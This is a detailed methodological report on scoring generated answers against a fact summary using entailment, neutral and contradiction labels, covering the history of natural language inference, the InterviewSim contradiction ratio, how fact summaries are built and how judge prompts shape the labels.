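# Scoring generated text against a fact summary with entailment labels and contradiction ratios

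## What the score measures and where it comes from

The contradiction ratio measures how often a language model contradicts established facts about a person when it answers questions about them or speaks as them. For example, a speaker's profile contains the fact "i'm 40 years old". When someone asks this speaker to be friends, the model, replying as the speaker, says that it would love to and that it is 50. This reply is labeled a contradiction. In *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts*, Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020) took this example from the output of a dialogue model they were trying to make more consistent.

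To compute the contradiction ratio, an evaluator first prepares a fact summary, a short text of established facts about the person. The system under test then writes a response to each question on a list. A second language model, the judge, reads the fact summary and each response and assigns one of three labels: entailment if the summary supports the response, contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral if neither holds. The contradiction ratio is the share of scored responses labeled contradiction. Twelve contradictions among 200 scored responses give a ratio of 6%, and a lower ratio is better. Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) define the measure this way in *InterviewSim*. The labels are much older than the models that now assign them, and researchers have defined them differently enough to change the count.

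### Natural language inference

The three labels come from natural language inference, a task in which a system receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how the second relates to the first. Early researchers called the task recognising textual entailment, and Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini set up a public challenge under that name. Under their deliberately informal definition, published in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), a text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer its meaning from the text. For example, a reader of a sentence about a visit to Peugeot's renovated car factory can infer that Peugeot manufactures cars.

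Two of the 2005 annotation rules matter a good deal for facts about people. The text has to support the whole hypothesis, so a single unsupported detail is enough to rule out entailment. And near-certainty will do. One text reported that a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 had killed a cardinal, and the annotators accepted that the cardinal died in 1993, although he could in theory have died of his wounds a few months later. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* has the later standard wording, under which a typical human reader would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. (Taken literally, this turns a popular fallacy into an entailment. Asking what the reader would be justified in inferring avoids the problem.)

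The 2005 challenge allowed only two answers, true and false. Hypotheses that the text refuted and hypotheses on which it had no bearing were both labelled false, so a contradiction ratio could not be computed from the labels. A pilot task in 2007 separated these two cases. According to Stanford NLP Group's *RTE3 pilot*, the aim was to push systems towards more precise distinctions, and the fourth challenge adopted the three-way decision. Under the pilot's rule, a text and a hypothesis contradict each other if a human reader would most likely conclude that they could not both be true.

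Voorhees (2008), in *Contradictions and Justifications*, counted only 72 contradictions among the 800 test pairs, and the systems of the day caught just 12% of them. That detection rate is now out of date, but the human disagreement in the same data is less so. Two assessors labelled every pair independently, and of the 120 pairs that at least one of them marked as a contradiction, both marked only 66. Some of the disputes were about how much background knowledge to assume, or about whether Hollywood counts as Los Angeles.

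In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) define two sentences as contradictory when they are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". This is looser than the strict logical standard, which requires that no possible world make both sentences true and which they considered too narrow to be useful. Under their definition, "Sally sold a boat to John" contradicts "John sold a boat to Sally", even though each might have sold the other a boat. Both texts must also concern the same event. Without this condition, a sentence giving the diameter of Pluto's moon would contradict one giving the diameter of Titan. They collected 131 contradictions from news, Wikipedia and similar sources, and mismatched numbers were the largest class, at 29%.

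The same-event condition is hard to apply. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, give the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but are neutral if they describe different ones. If every pair were assumed to describe a single event, "I had a sandwich for lunch today" would absurdly contradict a report of Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court. To avoid these problems, the researchers tied both sentences to one photograph. Workers saw only its caption and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For two dogs running through a field, these could be animals outdoors, puppies chasing a stick,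 and pets sitting on a couch. The resulting Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) corpus has 570,152 sentence pairs.

Its successor MultiNLI extended the method to ten genres of written and spoken English and about 433,000 pairs. For each premise, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, asked for one hypothesis that is necessarily true or appropriate whenever the premise is true (entailment), one that is necessarily false or inappropriate (contradiction), and one to which neither condition applies (neutral). Even with these definitions, people disagreed about some labels. One pair has the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis that the speaker enjoys cheese too much to abstain from dairy. Of the four people who checked it, three chose neutral and one chose entailment.

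A contradiction can be defined as a claim that is "necessarily false" given the fact summary, or more loosely as one that is "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously" with it. For example, a person might live in Chicago according to the summary, while the response mentions walking home every evening through the streets of Boston. This is neutral under the strict definition, because a person can have two homes, but a contradiction under the looser one. The same responses therefore get a higher contradiction ratio under the looser definition. In practice, the judge's prompt determines which definition applies.

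In this scheme the fact summary is the premise and the response is the hypothesis. The order matters for entailment, since "I have two dogs" entails "I have a pet" but not the reverse. It does not matter for contradiction, because two texts that cannot both be true conflict in either order. Having one person as the subject of both texts reduces the ambiguity about whether they describe the same thing, but a summary may still describe one wedding and the response another. The texts are also much longer than those the task was designed for. Hypotheses in SNLI cluster around seven words, while the real interview answers that Li and colleagues collected average 84.5 words, and a fact summary contains many sentences.

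### From summaries and personas to real people

Two groups of researchers had already used natural language inference to check generated text. One group worked on automatic summarisation, where a model condenses a news article and may get facts wrong. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) credits Falke and colleagues (2019) with the founding idea, that the source document should entail a factually consistent summary. In that literature "summary" means the generated text being tested, whereas the fact summary in this report is the reference.

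Ready-made inference models did poorly at the job. The 2021 survey says this was because their training sentences looked unlike news articles and because they relied on shortcuts such as word overlap. Long premises also required skills that single sentences did not, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) built training data for the purpose by altering sentences from source documents by rule. They trained a model to tell which sentences were still consistent and to mark the words that supported or broke the consistency. It substantially outperformed models trained on the standard inference datasets. Other researchers replaced entailment with question answering, checking whether a question gets the same answer from the summary as from the document. *Evaluating the Factual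 Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (2022) sorts most of the field's metrics into these two families, entailment and question answering.

The other group worked on chatbots with an assigned persona, usually a handful of sentences about an invented speaker. Such a chatbot might say that it was a lawyer and, one question later, a doctor. In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) treated this as inference between two sentences, an utterance and a persona fact. Annotators reduced each persona sentence to a triple, such as (i, have_pet, dog), and the researchers built contradictions by swapping one element, for example changing three sisters to four. They also stretched the definition of contradiction further than de Marneffe and colleagues had, counting two utterances as contradictory if the same persona was unlikely to say both.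 This covers the lawyer and the doctor, even though one person can hold both qualifications.

The resulting dataset, Dialogue NLI, showed how much the kind of text matters. A classifier trained on it reached 90% accuracy on its most carefully checked test set, while the same classifier trained on SNLI's photo captions reached 47%. Welleck and colleagues then used a classifier of this kind to push contradicting candidates down a chatbot's list of possible replies. On questions about what the speaker has, such as pets or family, the share of cases with a contradicting reply in first place fell from 32.5% to 9%. (The test sets contained contradicting candidates on purpose, so neither figure is a natural error rate.)

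Mesgar and colleagues moved the classifier into training, as part of a reward that penalised contradiction twice as heavily as it rewarded entailment. Their evaluation score resembles the contradiction ratio. They paired every response with every persona fact, subtracted the number of contradictions from the number of entailments, and divided by the number of pairs. For the model without the extra training, the classifier labelled 1.8% of pairs as contradictions, while seven human judges, reading 100 responses, put the rate at 17.7% of responses. Part of the gap arises because the judges labelled each response once against the whole persona, while the classifier labelled it separately against each of four or five facts. A response that conflicts with a single fact therefore adds one contradiction and three or four other labels. If every contradicting response conflicted with only one fact,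 17.7% of responses would be roughly 4% of pairs, still about double the classifier's figure. The classifier was small by present standards and its error rate is of historical interest, but the denominator has the same effect with any judge.

Research on invented personas has continued along these lines, and *MoCoRP* (2025) still describes consistency in terms of entailment, neutral and contradiction. InterviewSim, from Salesforce Research, applies the labels to real people. Li and colleagues collected 23,536 interview transcripts of 1,000 public figures, from musicians and athletes to scientists, and extracted 671,424 question-answer pairs from them. The oldest 80% of each person's transcripts are available to the systems under test. The newest 20% supply the test questions and the held-out answers, the person's real answers that the systems never see. Each system answers the questions as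 the person would, some working from a name alone, others from a Wikipedia profile or up to 1,000 earlier interview answers. Four metrics then score the output:

- content similarity, a rating from 1 to 5 of how closely a response matches the held-out answer;
- factual consistency, for which the contradiction ratio is the measure;
- personality similarity, a comparison of inferred Big Five traits;
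- accuracy on multiple-choice questions about facts from the interviews.

In one of the published contradictions, a person told an interviewer "I consume about 800 milligrams a day", and the simulated answer was between 100 and 250. Unlike the persona work by Mesgar and colleagues, InterviewSim gives each response one label against the whole fact summary and ignores entailments in the final score. It also uses general-purpose language models with written instructions instead of a trained classifier.

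### Consistency and truth

All three labels describe how two texts relate, not whether either text is true. In *Factuality*, a set of university lecture slides, O'Connor (2025) says more generally that the factuality of a language model's output is relative to the documents it is checked against. If a person's home town is Leeds, a judge that labels correctly will still produce all of the following.

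| Fact summary | Response | Label | Is the response true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home town: Leeds | "My home town is York" | Contradiction | No |
| Home town: York (an error) | "My home town is Leeds" | Contradiction | Yes |
| Home town: York (an error) | "My home town is York" | Entailment | No |
| No home town given | "My home town is York" | Neutral | No |

Fact summaries sometimes contain errors. Li and colleagues had a language model write the summaries from the held-out answers, and when a researcher checked 300 statements from them against the source, 10 contradicted it. A system that gives the right answer on one of those 10 points can be marked as contradicting the summary. The check also could not catch errors in the transcript itself. If a public figure misremembers a date or embellishes a story in an interview, a faithful summary will repeat the error.

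The neutral row of the table probably matters more in practice, because a short fact summary leaves out most of a life. A system can invent a brother, a childhood illness or a first job without lowering its score, as long as the summary doesn't mention the subject. By contrast, FActScore, a 2023 method for scoring generated biographies that O'Connor's slides also cover, splits a text into single statements and calculates the percentage that a knowledge source supports, so an invented brother lowers the score.

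Two true statements can also conflict because they were made at different times. A person might say they are 40 in one interview and 50 in another ten years later. If the fact summary gives the first age without its date, the second age contradicts it.

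## Preparing the fact summary

A judge can label a response a contradiction only if the fact summary covers the response's subject. The contradiction ratio therefore depends on what the evaluator included in the summary as well as on the system's responses, so two careful evaluators can get different ratios from the same responses.

### How InterviewSim makes its summaries

Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write the fact summaries. For each person, the model read the held-out answers and their questions and extracted key biographical information, beliefs and experiences. The held-out answers come from the most recent 20% of each person's interviews. There are 140,799 of them across all 1,000 people, or about 141 each. Based on the average length of an interview answer, the model condensed roughly 12,000 words about each person.

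The main advantage of building the summary from held-out interview answers is that it covers the topics the test asks about, because the test questions come from the same interviews. If an interviewer asked a singer about her first job, her real answer is part of the material for the summary, so a response that invents a different job can contradict the summary. Using held-out answers also keeps the reference out of the systems' prompts.

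The summary records only what the person said during one period. The main comparison uses 100 people with especially long interview records, and 91% of its test questions (27,561 of 30,355) come from interviews after GPT-4.1's training cutoff of 1 June 2024. An actor who spent that time promoting one film may have a summary mostly about that film, with little on school, marriage or earlier work. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation treats each person as static.

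A smaller problem is that GPT-4.1 wrote both the summaries and the responses in this comparison. If it learned something false about a celebrity in training, the error could in principle appear in both, and the judge would then label the response as entailment. Using a different model for the summaries would make this less likely.

### Wikipedia, fact lists and triples

Wikipedia is an alternative source. An article covers a person's whole life, not just the last few interviews, and its editors can correct what the person misremembers. But many articles contain little information. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) sampled 10,000 random articles about people, places, events and other subjects, excluding very short ones. The median article had 311 words, and a language model extracted an average of 16.8 facts per article. *PolitNuggets* (Zhu, 2026), a benchmark built on the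 careers of 400 politicians, describes systematic gaps in Wikipedia's coverage, particularly for officials outside the United States.

Articles also tend to leave out what interviewers ask about. In InterviewSim, 27.7% of the question-answer pairs concern motivations and values, and an encyclopedia seldom records how a musician defines success. With Wikipedia as the reference, the judge would label most responses to such questions neutral. Wikipedia is also a problem as the reference when a system has the person's Wikipedia profile in its prompt, as two of InterviewSim's do, because the judge would be comparing that system's responses with text already in the prompt.

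Web pages can fill some of the gaps. Giordano and Razniewski retrieved up to 20 pages per subject, and the search snippets yielded another 93.7 facts on average. But when they retrieved more pages for 100 of the subjects, the first 20 contained only 55% of the information in 50 pages and 41% of that in 200.

Some evaluators work from a short list of facts instead. For *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) prepared bullet-point biographies of 524 well-known computer scientists. According to the paper's appendix, the facts came from Wikipedia, so the lists share its errors and omissions. For each fact, the researchers asked ChatGPT whether a generated biography was consistent with it. They noted that their score would miss false statements that no bullet covered.

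Later papers have continued to use the lists, with the same limit. *Integrative Decoding* (2024) asked models for only five achievements per scientist, because longer answers might go beyond what the Wikipedia reference covers. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used the lists to score biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. An evaluator who wants a source independent of Wikipedia has to collect facts from public records or ask the person, which is slow but may be the only option for a private individual.

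A third format is the subject-relation-object triple, such as (Mikhail Pashnin, dateOfBirth, 11 May 1989). Each triple states one thing, so triples are easy to count and check. *LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used rules to generate triples about a central person and turned each one into a sentence. A judge then checked whether a generated biography included it. Triples work well for birthplaces and employers, but they have no natural place for when a claim held or who made it. A remark from one interview therefore becomes a permanent trait, as in (Dana Reyes, dislikes, touring). Zhu handles timing by storing each job as a role, an organisation and a time interval. Ordinary sentences are probably better for opinions.

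### Writing the statements

Dana Reyes is an invented musician. Her fact summary has six statements:

1. Dana Reyes was born in Leeds in 1984.
2. She trained as a nurse.
3. Her first album came out in 2011.
4. She has two children.
5. She has been vegetarian since 2015.
6. In 2022 she said that she disliked touring.

Even for a summary this short, the evaluator has to choose the sources and, with interviews, decide whose words count. If a host remarks that Dana must have hated nursing and Dana changes the subject, the remark should stay out of the summary, but a model reading the transcript may well include it. *HaluMem* (2025), a test of software that extracts facts about a user from conversations, planted similar false details that the assistant mentioned and the user never confirmed. On the shorter of its two datasets, the systems ignored between 45% and 81% of these details and stored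 the rest. An extraction prompt for interviews should therefore limit the summary to facts the interviewee stated or confirmed.

Facts that can change need dates. Giordano and Razniewski sorted 100 of their subjects by how stable the knowledge about them is. It will never change for 46% of them, such as dead people and historical events, is unlikely to change for 29%, and is likely to change, possibly soon, for the remaining 25%. They put young, living public figures in this last group, and these are the people an interview simulation is most likely to cover.

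Some facts can be rewritten so that they stay true over time. An age becomes a birth year, and "vegetarian for ten years" becomes "vegetarian since 2015". The number of Dana's children may change, so it is better to date the statement, as in "She had two children as of a 2023 interview". Without the date, if a response mentions a third child, the judge cannot distinguish an invention from a recent birth.

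When the sources span several years, the extracting model also has to detect when a new fact replaces an old one. The best of the six systems in *HaluMem* made 62% of the required updates on the shorter dataset, and the others made fewer than half. Nearly all the failures were missed updates, not wrong ones. An old fact left in the summary can cause the judge to mark an accurate response as a contradiction.

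Opinions raise a different question because people can change their minds. InterviewSim's summaries mix facts, opinions and personal characteristics, and its judge is instructed to be lenient because opinions evolve. *HaluMem* gives each invented user a separate stable core profile, changing state (career, health, relationships) and set of preferences.

The wording of an opinion in the summary can determine the label. A response in Dana's name that says "I love being on the road" contradicts "She dislikes touring" but does not strictly contradict "In 2022 she said that she disliked touring", since both can be true. The dated version is more accurate and will produce fewer contradictions. This may partly explain why InterviewSim's ratio is below 3.5% for questions about motivations and values but roughly 16% to 23% for questions about social identity, such as age, education and occupation.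 Li and colleagues attribute the higher ratio to the precise recall that social identity questions require. But the lower ratio could come from good simulation, the leniency rule or vague statements of opinion in the summaries, and the ratio alone is not enough to tell which. An evaluator who lists opinions separately can at least report the ratio with and without them.

Numbers should go into the summary exactly as the source gives them. One model that Giordano and Razniewski tested gave Pashnin's date of birth as 11 May 1986. The error was plain because the reference had 11 May 1989, but it would have been missed if the reference had only "born in the late 1980s". Adding precision is also a mistake. If Dana said she had "about forty" guitars and the summary lists 40, a response of 42 becomes a contradiction.

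Extraction is also less reliable for fine detail. Zhu scored career histories compiled by AI systems from 0 to 1 for completeness and accuracy. For American politicians, xAI's Grok 4 Fast scored 0.77 when only the role, organisation and year had to match, and 0.50 when the months and exact job title also had to match.

A longer summary covers more but gives the judge more text to search for the relevant statement. For very large references, evaluators retrieve only the passages that seem relevant to each claim. Giordano and Razniewski had an average of 464 passages per subject and showed the judge ten at a time. As a check, they submitted the reference's own facts as if a model had generated them. The judge found support for about 91% of the facts from Wikipedia but only 56% of those from the web. The researchers attribute the lower web figure mostly to retrieval that missed the right passage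 and to facts that were noisy or off topic. A summary of 40 or even 100 sentences fits easily into a prompt, so the judge can read all of it without retrieval.

Finally, sources disagree. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, sampled 700 facts from the English Wikipedia and confirmed that 23 of them (3.3%) contradicted something else in the encyclopedia. Their search could miss contradictions, so the real share is probably higher. In a larger collection of such conflicts that they also built, 54.7% were numerical, and 42% of those (nearly a quarter of all the conflicts) were off by one, often in a date or year.

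If one source dates Dana's first album to 2011 and another to 2012, a summary that gives only 2011 makes a response of 2012 count as a contradiction, although the evaluator doesn't know that it is wrong. Writing "2011 or 2012 (sources differ)" avoids this and still makes a response of 2009 count as a contradiction. Giordano and Razniewski instead have the judge answer neutral whenever the passages both support and contradict a claim. With a short summary, it is simpler to settle each conflict once, before scoring starts. An evaluator who waits until the responses have been collected can be tempted to pick the source that suits a favoured system.

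### Wrong statements

Zhu used a search service to verify 2,243 facts about 100 politicians and found 82 of the facts wrong (3.66%). This error rate is close to the 3.3% (10 of 300) in the audit of InterviewSim's summaries.

An error rate of one in 30 sounds low, but a summary contains many statements. If errors are independent, the chance that a summary of 40 statements contains at least one is

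1 − (1 − 10/300)^40 ≈ 0.74

or about 74%. The average such summary contains 1.3 errors. A sample of 300 leaves some uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 1.8% to 6.0%, which puts the chance of at least one error between 52% and 92%. Independence is also doubtful, since one garbled transcript can produce several wrong statements about the same person. In that case fewer summaries contain errors, but the affected ones contain more.

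An error in the summary does more harm when more questions ask about it. Suppose Dana's summary wrongly dates her first album to 2001, and two of 200 questions ask for the date. A system that correctly answers 2011 both times gets two contradictions, which adds one percentage point to its ratio, while a system that answers vaguely without giving a year gets none. Errors in the summary therefore penalise the better-informed system, and they matter most when ratios are low or close together.

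Checking every summary statement by hand is feasible for a few people but laborious for a thousand. A faster method is to check only the statements behind the contradictions. InterviewSim's judge writes an explanation with each label, so a reviewer can usually see which statement it involves and look it up in the source. This removes false contradictions but misses false entailments, where a response repeats an error in the summary.

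### Missing statements

Checking a sample of statements from the summary cannot detect missing facts. *HaluMem* measured both inaccurate and missing facts against a list of the facts that each system should have extracted. In the table, "found" is the share of listed facts that the system extracted, and "accuracy" covers only extracted facts that correspond to a listed one. The longer dataset has the same invented users but adds a lot of irrelevant conversation.

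| System | Found, shorter dataset | Accuracy, shorter | Found, longer dataset | Accuracy, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 86.3% | 3.2% | 88.0% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 92.2% | 6.2% | 88.6% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 90.3% | 53.0% | 85.8% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 86.3% | 81.9% | 82.3% |

The share of facts Mem0 found fell from 43% to 3% while its accuracy rose slightly, so an audit of accuracy alone would have missed the problem. The systems tested were commercial memory products from 2025 that processed long conversations one session at a time. A current model reading a few interviews at once probably misses far fewer facts, but a 3.3% error rate doesn't show how many it misses.

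Omitting facts from the summary lowers the contradiction ratio. Suppose a system gives 20 responses as Dana, and four of them are false. The table shows the labels they receive when scored against the full summary and against one without the statements about her children and her diet.

| Response | Full summary | Shorter summary |
|---|---|---|
| "I was born in Bradford." | Contradiction | Contradiction |
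| "My first album came out in 2009." | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| "I only have the one child." | Contradiction | Neutral |
| "I've never given up meat." | Contradiction | Neutral |
| Contradiction ratio | 4/20 = 20% | 2/20 = 10% |

The ratio halves, even though the responses are identical and the judge made no mistake. More generally, let f be the share of responses that conflict with some fact of the person's life, and c the share of those conflicts for which the summary contains the fact. If every label is correct, the contradiction ratio is f × c. With f at 20%, the ratio is 8.6% when c is 43% and 14.8% when c is 74%.

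For this reason, ratios from different summaries are not comparable. Comparing systems is safer when all of them are scored against the same summary, and Giordano and Razniewski make this argument for their own rankings. The argument holds if the systems make errors on similar subjects. If one system invents relatives and another invents jobs, a summary that covers only careers will favour the one that invents relatives.

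Differences between people are harder to interpret. When Li and colleagues extended three of their methods from the 100 people with the longest records to all 1,000, the contradiction ratios rose from 6.1–7.1% to 8.5–9.0%. They attribute the rise to the other 900 people having fewer earlier interview answers. But those 900 also have fewer held-out answers, about 123 each compared with 304 for the first 100. If their summaries contain fewer facts as a result, some of their contradictions were labeled neutral, and the real difference is larger than reported.

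To measure omissions, the evaluator has to start from the source. A person lists the facts in a sample of held-out answers and counts how many appear in the summary. This gives a rough estimate of c to report beside the ratio. Dated statements show some gaps without this work, because a career history that jumps from 2011 to 2019 is probably missing something. Zhu checked coverage by inspecting the politicians' timelines by hand. To raise coverage, Zhu had several AI systems search the web for the same politician and added each new fact to a common list if a judge model found that the evidence supported it.

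## Deciding between entailment, neutral and contradiction

Two evaluators can get different contradiction ratios from the same fact summary and responses if their judges have different instructions about what counts as a conflict. InterviewSim's prompt is a useful starting point because its instructions are short and each affects the ratio in a predictable direction.

### InterviewSim's prompt

Li and colleagues give the judge the role of an expert fact-checker and show it the fact summary, the question and the response. They define the labels roughly as follows:

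- contradiction: the response conflicts with the summary on dates, places, people, events, opinions or the order of events;
- entailment: the summary supports the response, and any opinions match;
- neutral: neither applies, for example because the summary does not cover the subject or the response is too vague.

Under the strictest of the five guidelines that follow, the judge should choose contradiction only for "a clear, direct conflict". This lowers the contradiction ratio by excluding conflicts that depend on assumptions about how people usually live, such as that of the Chicago resident who walks home through Boston.

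The guideline is less helpful when a conflict has to be inferred. Suppose a response includes the claim that Dana Reyes, the invented musician, turned 30 in the year of her first album. Her summary lists 1984 as her birth year and 2011 as the album's release year, so she turned 27 that year. Neither date conflicts with the response on its own, but together they do. Contradiction is probably the intended label, since the definition includes the order of events, but a judge that takes "direct" literally could choose neutral. An evaluator can settle this by specifying in the prompt that conflicts that follow from arithmetic or the meaning of words count as contradictions.

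Under the next guideline, the judge should label information missing from the summary as neutral, not as a contradiction. This probably lowers the contradiction ratio more than any other rule, because a summary leaves out so much of a person's life.

The definition of contradiction includes opinions, which raises the contradiction ratio. But under one guideline, the judge should be lenient because opinions can change over time, and this lowers the ratio. Leniency makes sense when the summary is several years older than the response. It makes less sense in InterviewSim, where the summary and the test questions come from the same interviews. If a singer told an interviewer that she hated touring, and the system answers that same question by saying she loves it, the system got her opinion wrong, because she had no time to change her mind.

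The remaining guidelines also lower the contradiction ratio. The judge should assess factual accuracy and ignore style, so a flippant reply from a solemn person is not a contradiction. It should also prefer neutral when uncertain, although judges don't always use neutral when they should.

All five guidelines make contradictions rarer than the label definitions alone would, so ratios from this prompt are not comparable with ratios from a less cautious one. The guidelines still leave a lot to the judge's discretion. When Li and colleagues gave the same prompt and responses to three judges, the ratio for the system that worked from a name alone was 7.1% with GPT-4o, 16.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 19.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. An evaluator can measure the effect of a particular guideline by running one judge on the same responses with and without it.

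A smaller problem is that the output format puts the label before the explanation, so a judge that does no reasoning beforehand picks a label and then justifies it. Asking for the explanation first is an easy change.

### Six responses by Dana Reyes

According to her summary, Dana was born in Leeds in 1984, trained as a nurse, released her first album in 2011, has two children, has been vegetarian since 2015 and said in 2022 that she disliked touring. The table shows how six responses should be labelled under InterviewSim's rules.

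| Question | Response | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Where are you from? | "I grew up in Leeds." | Neutral |
| How did your recording career start? | "My first album came out in 2012." | Contradiction |
| Do you have a family? | "I have a daughter." | Neutral |
| What do you think of life on the road? | "I love touring." | Neutral |
| When did you release your first album? | "In 2011, and my three kids still tease me about it." | Contradiction |
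| Are you close to your parents? | "I'd rather not talk about that." | Neutral |

"I grew up in Leeds" is neutral because people often grow up somewhere other than their birthplace. Someone who asks what a typical reader would infer might choose entailment instead, but that would not change the contradiction ratio. "I grew up in York" is neutral for the same reason, even if it is false.

The album date is off by only one year, but the prompt allows no margin for dates. An evaluator who considers this error trivial has to add a tolerance to the prompt.

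"I have a daughter" is compatible with having two children, and the summary does not mention whether they are girls or boys. The label is harder to choose if the interviewer asked how many children Dana has, because her answer would then suggest that she has only one child. Linguists call this an implicature, something listeners infer from a speaker's choice of words although the words do not strictly state it.

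Researchers have long disagreed about whether inference labels should take account of implicatures. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, trace the dispute to 2005, when Zaenen and colleagues asked for a definition that kept entailment and implicature apart. Manning replied in 2006 that annotators should make the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures. Manning's view seems better for Dana's response. "I have a daughter" is a wrong answer when the question is how many children she has, so contradiction is the more useful label there, though the same sentence is a fine reply to "Do you have a family?"

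"I love touring" is neutral because the summary dates Dana's dislike to 2022, and the leniency rule also supports that label. If the question were about how she felt in 2022, the label would be contradiction.

The response about the album and the three kids is partly right and partly wrong. InterviewSim has no guideline for mixed responses, but under its definition of contradiction, a single conflict is enough to make the whole response a contradiction. *Benchmarking Query-Conditioned Natural Language Inference* (Canby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier researchers labelled whole documents the same way. Splitting the response into claims would give the correct album date separate credit. The conflict would be less clear if the summary gave a date for the number of children.

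The refusal is neutral because it makes no claim about Dana's life. Refusals therefore lower the ratio, and a system that refused every question would score a perfect 0%. But some refusals make a claim. "I'm an AI, so I wasn't born anywhere" conflicts with Dana's birth in Leeds if the judge reads it as Dana speaking. The evaluator should decide before scoring whether to count such replies as contradictions or record them separately.

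### InterviewSim's published contradictions

Li and colleagues published four examples of contradictions, one for each category of question. All come from a system that retrieves the person's most relevant earlier interview answers. The examples show each response beside the person's held-out answer, but the judge was given the fact summary instead of that answer. The accuracy of a label therefore depends on what the summary includes from the interview.

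The clearest example is the daily intake of 800 milligrams, which the system gave as 100 to 250. Both answers give a daily amount in response to the same question, and 800 is more than three times the top of the simulated range. If the summary includes the 800-milligram figure, the simulated answer directly contradicts it.

The example about birthday plans is much weaker. The person's real answer mentions friends, and the simulated one was "I'll probably have dinner with my family and a few close friends". Li and colleagues class this as a fabricated event. It may well be one, but a fabricated event does not necessarily contradict the summary. A dinner with family does not rule out another celebration with friends, and "probably" makes the response a guess about the future. Neutral is therefore the better label under the rules on both missing information and uncertainty, unless the summary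 describes plans for the same birthday that leave no room for the dinner.

In the example about values, the system answered "No, I don't feel like I have to explain myself", which Li and colleagues describe as the reverse of the person's stated belief. The person had said yes, so the conflict is direct, but a judge could still choose neutral under the guideline on changing opinions. Contradiction is the better label here because the real answer and the test question come from the same interview, though the prompt omits this fact.

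In the last example, which concerns personality, the simulated person calls an experience "lovely" and compares it to being a dog that gets a treat. Li and colleagues count this as the reversal of a trait. That is hard to defend if the summary describes only the person's general temperament, because reserved people enjoy some things too. It is easier to defend if the summary records how the person felt about that particular experience.

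So only the 800-milligram example is a contradiction on almost any reading. Four examples are far too few to estimate how many labels are disputable, but they suggest that disputes are more common when a question has no single factual answer. An evaluator could check this by reading a sample of contradictions from each category.

### Why the judge needs the question

Many replies cannot be labeled without the question. If Dana's entire response is "In 2011", the label is entailment if the question was about her first album, contradiction if it was about becoming vegetarian, and neutral if it was about finishing her training as a nurse.

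Canby and colleagues show that the right label can depend on the question even when both texts are complete sentences. "Jack is working in the park" and "Jack is sleeping in the park" contradict each other in an ordinary inference dataset. But if the question is "Where is Jack?", both give the same answer, and the label becomes entailment. The researchers call this task query-conditioned inference. One of their examples compares two biographies of the actor Lanny Flaherty, one from Wikipedia and one written by a language model. The biographies agree on his profession but give different dates of birth, so the right label depends on whether the question is about his profession or his date of birth.

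They then measured how well five OpenAI and Google models chose labels with and without the question. The score was balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two possible labels so that guessing gives about 50%. On pairs of biographies, the models averaged 79.5% with the question and 66.6% without it. These models are now old, but even a much better model would lose some accuracy without the question, because it would have to give the same label to every question about a pair, and each pair had 28 questions on average. Choosing each pair's most common label, with ties always resolved correctly, would have scored only 75%.

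The benefit was smaller on another dataset, in which a model had written each response to answer the question, and the average fell from 65.3% to 61.3%. InterviewSim resembles this dataset more than it resembles the biographies, since its responses are also answers to the test questions. Showing the question probably makes a large difference for short responses but little for most long ones.

An evaluator should not follow Canby and colleagues in labeling only what the question asks about. In their task, Dana's "In 2011, and my three kids still tease me about it" would be entailment, because the question was about the album. A contradiction ratio should still count the invented child. InterviewSim's judge compares the entire answer with the summary, but the prompt does not specify what the question is for. To remove the ambiguity, the prompt could tell the judge to use the question to interpret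 the response and to check everything in the response.

### Other conventions

Some hallucination detectors count neutral as an error. Lei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chain of Natural Language Inference for Reducing Large Language Model Ungrounded Hallucinations*, check a generated text against its source with the same three labels, and treat both neutral and contradiction as hallucination. A text passes if a reader would agree that it is true according to the source.

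The choice makes a large difference for Dana's six responses. Two are contradictions, so the contradiction ratio is 33%. Lei and colleagues discard sentences with no factual content, which removes the refusal. None of the other five is labeled entailment, so the error rate under their convention is 100%.

Their convention suits a system that is meant to repeat only what is in a source document, such as a news summariser, because anything extra in its output is a fault. But a person answering an interviewer is bound to mention things that a short fact summary leaves out, and many of them will be true. Dana, for example, may well have grown up in Leeds. Counting neutral as an error would penalise a system for true details missing from the summary, while ignoring neutral would leave invented ones unpenalised. Neither is satisfactory, but an evaluator who publishes the shares of all three labels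 at least allows readers to calculate both scores.

Conventions also differ when the reference contains conflicting evidence. Giordano and Razniewski label a statement neutral whenever the evidence points both ways. This counts against the model in their benchmark, because their precision score is the share of statements labelled entailment, but it helps a system scored by a contradiction ratio, because a neutral statement is not counted as a contradiction.

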